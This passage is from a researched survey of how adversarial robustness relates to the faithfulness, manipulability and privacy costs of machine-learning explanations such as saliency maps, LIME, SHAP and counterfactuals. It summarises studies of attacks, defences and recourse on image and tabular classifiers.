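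To test the relation, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and a further series on ImageNet, with increasing penalties on the size of the loss gradient. For each network they made 1,000 adversarial examples with three kinds of attack, including one by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

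For individual images, robustness and alignment were closely related on MNIST, but on ImageNet Etmann and colleagues found no visible correlation within any one network. Their explanation is that a network for a task as hard as ImageNet has to be far from linear. A buyer comparing two X-ray classifiers might therefore learn something about their robustness from how clear their maps typically are, but a radiologist can't conclude from one clear map that an attack wouldn't change that patient's diagnosis.

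Alignment is also a crude proxy for the quality of an explanation. It measures how closely the map resembles the image, so a map that copied the X-ray would get the highest possible alignment without explaining the diagnosis. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with quality. In MNIST, for instance, the background pixels are zero, so the map's values there add nothing to x · g, even if the absence of ink distinguishes two digits.

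### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a deeper explanation. Almost every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. The grids that could be real X-rays form a thin, smoothly curved surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all grids. A change along the manifold turns one realistic X-ray into another, for instance by spreading a pale patch through a lung, while a change off the manifold adds static that no X-ray machine would produce.

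Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, the share of a network's squared response that comes from off-manifold noise (unrealistic changes to the input) equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If a network responds much less to this noise than to realistic changes, its gradient must therefore consist almost entirely of realistic changes, which people can recognise.

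Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike, so it is less obvious why it should have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that sensitivity along the manifold is useful. A classifier that didn't react to a pale patch could not diagnose pneumonia, so reducing that sensitivity makes the ordinary loss worse. Sensitivity to static is not useful, so training can remove it without making the ordinary loss worse. They admit that they have no rigorous proof of this step for deep networks.

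Their experiments support it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, including gradient penalties, added noise and PGD, and raised the strength of each method in steps. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. To score the gradients, they compared them with the directions in which a separate image-generating model would change a picture to make it more realistic, using a measure of similarity that agrees well with human judgement. They found three stages:

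- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but still reacts to static, and its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The network ignores most static but still reacts to realistic changes. It remains accurate and its gradients are at their clearest. The name comes from the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible with perfect knowledge of the data.
- **Excessive robustness.** The network no longer reacts enough to realistic changes, and both its accuracy and the clarity of its gradients fall.

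More robustness therefore does not always make explanations better. A developer who keeps raising ε would eventually lose both accuracy and readable maps.

Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They proved that the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier highlight only the signal. When they added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was. But the signal includes anything that predicts the label in the data. If the corner mark is correlated with pneumonia in the training X-rays, it is part of the signal, and even the Bayes-optimal classifier for those data would highlight it.

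### Are the clearer maps more faithful?

A clear map may be merely more plausible. Shah and colleagues tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are really the ones that matter for the task. Their method, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network, ordinary or robust, and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top k percent of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k percent. Set all other pixels to zero.
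3. Train a new network from scratch on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

The result is positive if the gradient ranks the pixels well, and zero on average if the ranking is random. Without the retraining in step 3, a network trained only on whole photographs may fail on masked ones simply because they differ from its training data.

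Shah and colleagues averaged five runs on each of four sets of images: house numbers, clothing, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet with 80,000 photographs. The gradients of ordinary networks passed at every k only on the house numbers. On the clothing images, they were mostly no better than a random ranking. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they were worse, with negative results whenever k was below 40 percent, which means that the pixels a saliency map would show as dark were more useful to a new network for predicting the label than the bright ones.

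Networks trained with PGD did much better. Their results were positive on the house numbers and clothing at every k below 100 percent, and reasonably good on the two sets of photographs. They beat the ordinary networks by roughly 10 to 30 points on the house numbers with k at 10 percent. Training with a larger ε widened the gap between top and bottom pixels on all four sets.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR shows only which pixels a new network can learn from. With real photographs, nobody knows which pixels the original network used. The shape of the mask may also reveal the label. If a robust network's top pixels trace the outline of a horse, a new network could learn the outline and ignore what is inside it.

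They therefore built a data set in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image. Both ordinary and robust networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so neither kind depended on it. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the square and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

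Shah and colleagues propose "feature leakage" as the explanation, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. When they always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients stopped highlighting the square. In chest X-rays, pneumonia can appear in either lung, so an ordinary classifier's map might highlight both lungs of a patient who has it only in the left. A doctor could mistake this for pneumonia in the right lung.

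The BlockMNIST result is the best evidence that robust training can make gradients more faithful as well as visually cleaner, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a good map looks like. But the result covers only toy images and the plain gradient, and Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training reduces the leakage.

### A mixed result from medical images

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question for medical images and reported a less encouraging answer. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images, of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. They applied six attribution methods to each of three kinds of network: an ordinary one, one trained on very noisy images, and a Bayesian one, which treats its parameters as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through the calculation.

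On CIFAR-10, Nielsen and colleagues began with deletion and insertion, step-by-step versions of the tests that delete or keep the highlighted pixels. The two tests ranked the explanation methods in nearly opposite orders. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the network's internal activations, did worse than random on deletion but was the only method to beat random on insertion. Nielsen and colleagues note that Nourelahi and colleagues found the same contradiction in 2022 when comparing robust and ordinary networks.

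Nielsen and colleagues' own test repeatedly adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, instead of blanking out pixels, and records how much accuracy falls at each step. The faster accuracy falls compared with adding random noise, the more faithful the map. By this test, no kind of network had consistently better explanations across all the methods and data sets. Only the plain gradient and the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image reliably beat random noise. With the plain gradient, the Bayesian networks outperformed the other kinds. They conclude that robust networks in general "may not be more explainable", even though their maps look more plausible.

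The results of Nielsen and colleagues contradict those of Shah and colleagues less than they seem to. Nielsen and colleagues did not use adversarial training, and resistance to random noise gives little protection against an attack designed to fool the model. The comparison between their networks was also uneven, because the ordinary one had 84 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other two had 68 to 70 percent.

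A more serious objection is that the test partly measures how vulnerable the network is to attack, because adding a gradient to an image is close to what an attacker does. A robust network would lose accuracy slowly, and so score poorly, even if its map were perfectly faithful. The comparison with random noise only partly corrects for this, because adversarial training protects more against attacks than against noise. The test's similarity to an attack also favours the plain gradient over other maps. On balance, DiffROAR and BlockMNIST are better evidence about adversarial training, and EvalAttAI is a good reason not to extend their results to everything developers call robust.

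### Data other than images

The case for robust training is weaker for data such as loan applications or criminal records, because the main explanations for why it makes models easier to explain depend on properties of images. Tsipras and colleagues rely on people ignoring small pixel changes. An applicant's data has no such harmless changes. The number of missed payments can't change by less than one, and a change of one matters, while a small change in income may reflect a real difference between two people.

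A photograph also has a background that a network can learn to ignore. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if every input feature carries information about the label, even the best possible classifier has a gradient that covers all of them, and there is no reason to expect people to find that gradient readable. A lender who has already removed the useless columns from a table is close to this situation. With 20 columns, the map would have only 20 scores anyway.

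Improvements in faithfulness may carry over better than improvements in appearance. Shah and colleagues also tested lists of ten numbers, in which one of the first five revealed the label and the other nine were zero. An ordinary network's gradient was equally large at all five positions, regardless of which one revealed the label. The researchers proved that such a solution exists for very wide networks. An adversarially trained network's gradient was large only at the right position. If real records had this structure, an explanation of an ordinary lending model's decision might give an applicant a reason that applied to other applicants instead.

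But these lists were so simple that every network classified them perfectly. Real records are noisy, and their columns overlap. The linear example of Tsipras and colleagues suggests that robust training on such records would make the model ignore many weakly informative columns. The lender would have fewer reasons to state but would judge some applicants less accurately. A refused applicant might also have to change more to be accepted.

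### Training on explanations to gain robustness

If robustness improves gradients, improving gradients might also produce robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty for large input gradients to the loss:

min over θ of E [ L(x, y; θ) + λ ‖∇ₓ L(x, y; θ)‖² ]

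The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a very small change δ to the input, the loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓL, which can't exceed the length of δ times the length of the gradient. Halving the gradient therefore halves the largest increase in loss that a very small attack can cause. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), whose third chapter covers the same work, states the hypothesis behind the method, which is that smoother gradients with fewer extreme values should be easier to interpret and harder to exploit.

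Ross and Doshi-Velez found that, across several data sets and types of network, the penalty protected networks against transferred attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for one model and uses them on another. Attacks made for the regularised networks also fooled the other networks. Human raters found the regularised networks' mistakes on adversarial examples more reasonable than those of other networks.

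Transferred attacks are a limited test. They can catch a defence that merely hides its gradient, since the attacker takes the gradient from a different model. But an attacker with full access can look for weaknesses in the defended network itself, and usually does more damage. The penalty also controls the gradient only at the training images, so the loss could still be steep a short distance away. Etmann and colleagues partly addressed this worry by directly attacking a series of networks trained with the same kind of penalty. Typical robustness varied across the networks much as predicted from their gradients.

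A later comparison was less favourable to gradient regularisation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, included it among their baselines and attacked the resulting models directly with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy under attack by more than 30 points on two of eight photograph datasets and by about 5 points or less on three, but lowered it on the other three. On one of the eight, accuracy without any attack fell from 79 to 46 percent. This drop may mean that λ was too high for those images, so the method might do better with more careful tuning.

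An older method described by Chen and colleagues, "Right for the Right Reasons", also penalises the gradient, but only in places that experts consider irrelevant. A developer who already knew about the corner mark could use this method to stop an X-ray classifier from relying on it.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen and colleagues' own method, EGAT, combines adversarial training with training that controls the heat map. It adds three terms to the ordinary loss. The adversarial term penalises any change in the output or the Grad-CAM heat map when PGD alters an image. The explanation term penalises differences between the heat map and a guide map that marks where the evidence should be. The last term blends pairs of images from the same class and penalises wrong labels and heat maps that differ from a matching blend of the pair's heat maps.

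The experiments compared EGAT with ordinary training and six other methods on two image collections. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object from four sources, and Terra Incognita has about 11,000 pictures of animals from cameras at four places in the wild. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under the same ten-step PGD attack.

| Images | Ordinary training | Gradient regularisation | EGAT | EGAT without the explanation term |
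|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 39 | 72 | 98 | 97 |
| LabelMe | 4 | 4 | 56 | 56 |
| SUN09 | 7 | 12 | 52 | 55 |
| VOC2007 | 13 | 16 | 45 | 48 |
| Location 38 | 10 | 42 | 55 | 54 |
| Location 43 | 16 | 9 | 48 | 50 |
| Location 46 | 4 | 4 | 42 | 43 |
| Location 100 | 12 | 3 | 55 | 62 |

EGAT averages 56 percent over the eight sets, compared with 24 percent for the next best method, which trains a network to keep its heat maps consistent across different kinds of data. Without an attack, EGAT's accuracy is within three points of ordinary training or above it on every set. Chen and colleagues report that EGAT improves accuracy under attack by 37 percent and increases training time by 16 percent.

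Without the explanation term (the last column of the table), the method does better under attack on five sets, equally well on one and very slightly worse on two, so nearly all the robustness comes from the adversarial term. When Chen and colleagues removed the adversarial term and kept the explanation term, accuracy under attack fell to 4 percent on Location 46 and 7 percent on SUN09, about the same as with ordinary training, though it was 36 percent on Location 38. The adversarial term includes the penalty for changes in the heat map, so we can't tell from these figures whether stable explanations add anything to plain adversarial training. The most useful comparison would have been with plain PGD training of the kind Mądry and colleagues introduced, but it wasn't among the baselines.

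The explanation term does not consistently make explanations more faithful across the eight sets, although Chen and colleagues say it improves them enough to be worth using. On Location 46, deleting the highlighted region lowers the model's confidence by 58 points with the term and 38 without it, and a larger drop is better. But on the same images, keeping only the highlighted region lowers confidence by 52 points with the term and 33 without it, and on this test a smaller drop is better. Over all eight sets, the term improves the deletion score on four and the keeping score on only two.

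The attacks were reasonable but not the hardest available. Chen and colleagues also used the fast gradient sign method, a version of it with momentum, and an attack that uses an image generator to make more natural-looking changes. EGAT came first or close to it in nearly every test. But ten steps of PGD is a short search, and a network with ordinary training still classified 39 percent of the Caltech101 images correctly under it. This suggests a longer search would have found more failures, possibly in EGAT too. With larger values of ε, EGAT's accuracy on the wildlife pictures fell to between 10 and 20 percent, while most other methods were close to zero.

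The gains under distribution shift are modest. Chen and colleagues trained on one source of VLCS photographs and tested on another, in all 12 combinations. EGAT had the best average rank of the six methods, 2.17 against 2.83 for the runner-up, and never ranked below third. But when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, it got only 39 percent right, while gradient regularisation got 43 percent. Their theory predicts that a model changes its answer less in a new setting if it is insensitive to the background and its explanation changes slowly. However, the proof treats the explanation as the input gradient, while the experiments mostly use Grad-CAM, so the proof doesn't directly cover the method they tested.

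EGAT's guide map also limits its use in medicine. To avoid paying people to mark the relevant regions, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the photograph as the guide, assuming that brightness and contrast follow the outlines of objects. A chest X-ray is already greyscale, with bright bones and printed marks and dark healthy lungs, so this guide could draw the heat map towards the ribs and the corner of the film. When they used hand-marked regions instead, accuracy on unfamiliar photographs rose from 39 to 45 percent on SUN09 and from 47 to 57 percent on VOC2007. To get the same benefit, a hospital would probably need radiologists to mark the training X-rays.

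## Can explanations be fooled, or help an attacker?

Robust training can make heat maps clearer, but people can still tamper with them. An attacker can often alter an X-ray's heat map without changing the diagnosis by making tiny changes to the image. A model's owner can also build a discriminatory model so that LIME and SHAP report harmless-looking reasons for its decisions. Even accurate explanations can help outsiders copy the model or find its weak points.

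### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an invisible change to the image can substantially change the explanation without changing the predicted label. They search for such a change with a method like PGD, but each step increases the difference between the original and altered heat maps rather than the loss. They keep only altered images that still get the original label.

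They tested three attribution methods by attacking 512 ImageNet photographs that a standard network had classified correctly. The first method was the plain gradient. The second, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The third, DeepLIFT, passes the score back through the network, comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image.

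To measure the damage, they counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Even random changes of 8 steps per pixel, on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, left an average overlap of less than 30 percent. Deliberate attacks of the same size did far more damage, though integrated gradients held up better than the other two methods. In one example, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but all three maps now highlighted a cloud above the truck.

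Random noise changes the maps less than the figure suggests, because the top 1,000 pixels are a small part of a photograph and neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without a noticeable effect. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, while attacks designed to move the map's centre made the most visible difference. On this evidence, sensor noise is unlikely to direct a radiologist to the wrong lung, though a deliberate attack might.

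Like heat maps, influence functions can be fooled. They explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers with 97.5 percent accuracy. An attack with ε = 8 left, on average, only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. For one sunflower, the network became more confident in the right answer, while the explanation changed from images of sunflowers and yellow petals to images of pink and red roses.

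### Why the gradient turns so easily

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the effect to second derivatives. When an attacker adds a small change δ to an image x, the gradient of the score S changes by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H δ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how quickly each slope changes as each pixel changes. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so H is zero and nobody can move its map. The simplest model that an attacker can affect passes a weighted sum of the pixels through a curve g, so that S = g(w·x). If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight, each pixel's attribution changes by roughly the fraction

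ε Σ|wᵢ| · g″ / g′

The sum Σ|wᵢ| also determines how far an attacker can move a linear classifier's score, and it tends to grow with the number of pixels. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the much larger ImageNet photographs. But a linear classifier can't account for a map that moves from a truck to a cloud, because all the attributions change by the same fraction and the map looks the same once software rescales it. The pattern can change only if the network combines several weighted sums, because the attacker can then strengthen some and weaken others.

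Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can even choose the new map. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 random ImageNet pictures until each one's map closely matched that of an unrelated picture. A photograph of a dog, for instance, was given the map of a cat. In another case, the map spelled out a message saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The predicted label never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

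Their geometric account starts from all the images that get the same score, say 0.9 for pneumonia. These images form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface and points in the steepest direction. Along a straight contour line, the steepest direction stays the same, but around a sharp bend it turns quickly. Walking a distance of 1 along a circular contour turns it by about half a degree if the circle's radius is 100, but by 57 degrees if the radius is 1, even though the height stays the same.

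Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let d be the distance between two images along the surface. Then

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d ≤ β · C · d

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby and C depends on the network's weights. The number β describes how sharply the network's units bend. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its curvature is infinite. The softplus function replaces the kink with a smooth bend:

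softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A smaller β makes the bend gentler, which tightens the limit on how far the map can move. But C can be so large in a deep network that the bound rules out very little, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose keeping the original network for predictions and computing the explanation on a copy that uses softplus units with a β of about 1. In the earlier example, the classifier's score is the higher of two numbers, 0.51 for the left lung and 0.50 for the right, and its map jumps to the other lung if the numbers swap. With β = 1, the smoothed copy puts just over half of the gradient on the left lung and just under half on the right, so a swap barely changes the map. But the copy's score is about 1.2 instead of 0.51. The map is stable because it describes a different function from the one that made the diagnosis,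 so it could be less faithful.

In the experiments, smoothing the explanations of manipulated pictures restored maps close to the originals for all six methods. Attackers who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed maps, but they got much poorer matches to the maps they wanted. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, protected about as well, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus method needs one.

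### When a changed explanation is correct

A defender of saliency maps can reply, as Ghorbani and colleagues do themselves, that the explanation is still correct after the attack. The gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at a slightly different image, so if the two maps differ, the network behaves differently at the two images. Even the map that spells out a message is an accurate list of derivatives.

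This reply successfully defends the calculation, but a radiologist doesn't read a heat map as a list of derivatives. She wants to know which part of the film the diagnosis depends on, and answering that means considering changes the size of a lesion. To find out whether the diagnosis now depends on a different part, a tester would have to alter substantial parts of both images.

Suppose the map highlights the left lung before the attack and a corner of the film afterwards. The tester blanks out only the left lung in both images, then only the corner. If the pneumonia score for both images drops sharply without the lung but not without the corner, the model still relies on the lung and the new map is misleading. If the score for the altered film instead drops sharply without the corner but not without the lung, the model now relies on the corner and the new map is accurate. Both conclusions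 are less certain because the network wasn't trained on blanked-out images.

The comparisons by Ghorbani and by Dombrowski measure how far the maps moved, not whether the new maps are misleading. Smoothing reflects the network's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood than the plain gradient does, and it recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. This is indirect evidence that the attacks mostly changed the gradient at the finest scale and left the broader behaviour alone. If so, the new map would usually mislead a radiologist.

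If an invisible change did make the model reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, the model would be fragile in a way that tests of its outputs miss. Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the change that most affects the explanation usually points in a very different direction from the one that most affects the prediction. Developers who have tested a network against one kind of attack therefore can't assume it withstands the other.

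### Hiding a decision based on race

Testers can avoid the dispute by using a model whose rule they already know. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) does this to study dishonest model owners. In its scenario, a company wants to use a discriminatory model for decisions such as bail or credit. Regulators can send the model records and see its answers, but they can't inspect its code, so they rely on LIME or SHAP.

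LIME and SHAP both explain a decision by querying the model on artificial versions of a person's record. LIME adds random noise to the values, and SHAP replaces some of them with values from a set of background records. Many of these artificial records don't resemble any real person's record. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise them, then built a model that applied a discriminatory rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest. When LIME and SHAP were used on this model, their explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule.

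The experiments used the records of 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 American communities labelled by their rate of violent crime, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two data sets and only gender in the third. The harmless rule used one or two decoy features, which were invented features unrelated to race in the American data and the loan rate as a share of income in the German data. The table shows how often the decoys displaced race or gender from first place in the explanation, and how often the model built to fool SHAP still gave the same answer as the discriminatory rule.

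| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same answer as the discriminatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and zero afterwards, while the decoy's weight rose from zero to 0.42. A regulator who read the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the decision had depended on race.

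SHAP was harder to fool, especially with two decoys. Because its scores must add up to the full difference in output, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, including race, when no single feature accounts for that difference. The model built to fool SHAP also departed from the owner's discriminatory rule for 9 to 25 percent of people in the test data, because the detector misclassified their records as artificial. The model built to fool LIME followed the rule for everyone.

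Because Slack and colleagues wrote the rule themselves, we know that the basis for the model's decisions had not changed. LIME may still have accurately described the model's behaviour on the artificial records. The error is treating that behaviour as a guide to the decision about a real person.

Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based explanations have the same weakness. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to think so. According to its central theorem, a model's owner can keep its answers fixed on the data manifold, the thin surface of realistic inputs, and still freely choose its gradient at right angles to that surface. Most directions in a high-dimensional space point off the surface, so the owner has a lot of freedom to shape a gradient map without changing any decision on realistic inputs.

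Regulators could catch a model as crude as the one built for COMPAS without explanations, by comparing outcomes by race, because on real defendants it almost always gave one answer for African Americans and the other for everyone else. A subtler model that treated the groups differently only in borderline cases would be harder to find. An auditor could look for pairs of real people who differ in little except race, rather than change the race on one person's record, which might produce a combination that the detector classifies as artificial. An auditor with access to the code could look for the detector itself.

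### What explanations give away

Even an honest company may want to keep a model secret because it has commercial value, because people could game it, or because it could leak data about the people in its training set. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient explanations make this secrecy much harder to maintain.

For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single gradient explanation reveals all of them. Milli and colleagues proved that for a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units, an outsider who can request gradients needs on the order of h · log h queries to recover an exactly equivalent network, regardless of the number of input features, d. With predictions alone, the outsider needs roughly d times as many queries. Much of the saving arises because a gradient contains more numbers than a prediction.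 For an image of a handwritten digit, a prediction has at most ten numbers, while a gradient has one for each of the 784 pixels.

In experiments with deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its predictions. To copy a convolutional network for MNIST digits with 95 percent accuracy, they needed 10 queries with gradients or 1,000 without. For the same type of network on CIFAR-10, they needed 100 with gradients or 10,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. An outsider can also copy a network without suitable pictures. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced an MNIST copy that was 84 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for 10,000 ordinary queries.

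These figures assume a service that returns exact gradients, which Milli and colleagues describe as hypothetical. A hospital that shows doctors a coloured heat map reveals less about its model, and a lender that gives an applicant two reasons for a refusal reveals far less.

Counterfactual explanations can also help an attacker copy a model, because they lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above a secret income threshold somewhere between 0 and 51,200 euros. An outsider who gets only yes or no answers needs nine well-chosen questions to find the threshold to within 100 euros. A single statement such as "you would have been accepted with an income of 31,000 euros" may reveal it. If the lender explains only its refusals, a copy trained on those counterfactuals as if they were ordinary accepted applicants puts the boundary in the wrong place. *Model Reconstruction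 Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes a method that corrects this by using the fact that the counterfactuals lie near the boundary.

A copy harms the owner's business and also lets an attacker prepare attacks that transfer to the original model. Explanations can also reveal weak spots directly. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, describes a study in which attributions showed that a malware detector depended heavily on a few bytes in a program's header. Attackers could get malware past the detector by changing only those bytes. In another study, attackers who used SHAP to decide how to tamper with a detector's training data succeeded up to three times as often as attackers who used a simple search without explanations.

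Explanations may also expose the people in the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was used in training. If the training set came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's record was used reveals a diagnosis. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, explains that LIME can help the attacker because the simple model it fits around a record varies according to whether the record was in the training set. The attacker can look for that difference.

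### How far defences help

There is little recent evidence on defences. Cresswell still lists redrawn heat maps and hidden bias among the known conflicts between explanations and other goals, but he relies on the original attack papers and reports no test of a defence. He also set out to collect harmful interactions, so his survey shows that the problems are recognised, but not how often they arise. The 2026 method EGAT trains networks to keep their heat maps steady under attack, but its accuracy figures don't measure how well the maps would withstand an attack aimed at them.

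Smoothing makes heat maps harder to manipulate, but Milli and colleagues found that attackers could copy a network from SmoothGrad explanations about as quickly as from raw gradients. They used the SmoothGrad settings that gave the best-looking maps, so the maps that would be clearest to a doctor were also useful for copying the network.

Some explanation methods are more stable than others. Nadeem and colleagues cite experiments by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues in which gradient-based explanations were about four times as stable as LIME's. Cresswell notes that LIME's ranking of features can vary from run to run because it depends on the random noise and the number of artificial records. But Dombrowski and colleagues altered the explanation maps of every method they tried, including integrated gradients, so a more stable method makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

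An auditor who suspects hidden bias could compare explanations from two methods, such as LIME and SHAP. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings of a single method was much less useful. However, the two methods also often disagree about models that weren't built to deceive. Nadeem and colleagues used both to explain a classifier's decisions on 140 records of network traffic, and found a 25.5 percent disagreement rate between the methods' top three features. So a mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it's weak evidence of fraud.

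A more direct defence is to make the artificial records realistic. The deception by Slack and colleagues failed when their detector couldn't tell real records from artificial ones. LIME was highly vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, passed 0.8. SHAP began to be fooled at about 0.45, but race disappeared completely from its explanations only when the detector was very accurate. If an explanation method queried the model only with plausible records, a dishonest owner would have no way to tell those queries from real records. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against this deception and uses the COMPAS results of Slack and colleagues as a reference.

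Limiting queries can slow copying, but it works poorly for the models that are easiest to copy. A limit of 100 gradient queries per user would have stopped none of the MNIST copies, though it might hinder someone copying a larger network. Owners could also give detailed explanations only to staff and show outsiders a short list of reasons, but the people affected by a decision would then have less information than the people who made it.

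Differential privacy offers stronger protection for training data. It adds noise during training so that no single record can have much effect on the model. Cresswell cites experiments in which this noise made explanations much less faithful across many kinds of model and data. Developers can instead add the noise to the explanations, but the same patient's X-ray would then get a different explanation each time. Adversarial training can make the privacy problem worse. Song and colleagues, whom Cresswell also cites, tested six defences against adversarial examples, and all six made membership inference more successful.

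Using an interpretable model prevents some of these deceptions but gives up secrecy. If a court publishes a risk score made of three rules, nobody can pass off a false explanation of it, but anyone can copy it. Losing secrecy seems a minor drawback for a score that affects people's liberty. It is a bigger drawback for a fraud detector, because people who want to evade its rules have a strong interest in reading them.

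## Does robustness conflict with advice on how to change a decision?

A person who is denied a loan usually wants to know what to do differently. Adversarial training can make this advice worse, because a model that doesn't respond to an attacker's small changes may also not respond to an applicant's small improvements. The advice can also be fragile, in that two nearly identical applicants may get opposite suggestions, and a suggestion that works today may fail once the lender retrains the model.

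### One search with two uses

Suppose a lender's model computes a score f(x) from an applicant's record x and approves every score of 0 or more. Many methods for finding counterfactual explanations build on a search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. It looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x′, x)

Here s is a target score, d is the distance between the two records, and λ sets how much distance matters compared with reaching the target. A fraudster who wants the same application approved could minimise the same expression. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which common methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived upper limits on the distance between their answers.

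Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changes mean to people: "earn 3,000 euros more" has a meaning that thousands of tiny changes in brightness lack. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, names two formal differences: how the altered input relates to the true label, and how strictly it must stay close to the original. In lending, the true label is whether the applicant would repay. Paying off a debt may make someone a safer borrower, but picking a different "purpose of loan" from a menu does not. If the menu choice gets a loan for a person who will default, the altered application is an adversarial example. Either change could serve as a counterfactual explanation, which only has to alter the model's answer. As for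 closeness, an applicant wants the smallest possible change because every change takes effort, but an attacker can accept a larger one if nobody notices it.

A search for changes that would reverse a refusal often can't separate honest recourse from gaming, because nobody knows whether the applicant would repay after making the change. A defence against gaming may therefore obstruct recourse too. If the model would still refuse an applicant after any change of up to ε in each feature, the refusal is robust, and the applicant must change at least one feature by more than ε to be approved. But adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness for every applicant, and many would have needed a change larger than ε anyway, so only experiments can show how much recourse suffers in practice.

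### Cost and validity in experiments

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, compared recourse for ordinary and adversarially trained models on three data sets:

- German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, labelled as good or bad risks.
- Adult has 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year.
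- COMPAS has 18,876 American defendants, and the model decides whether to recommend bail.

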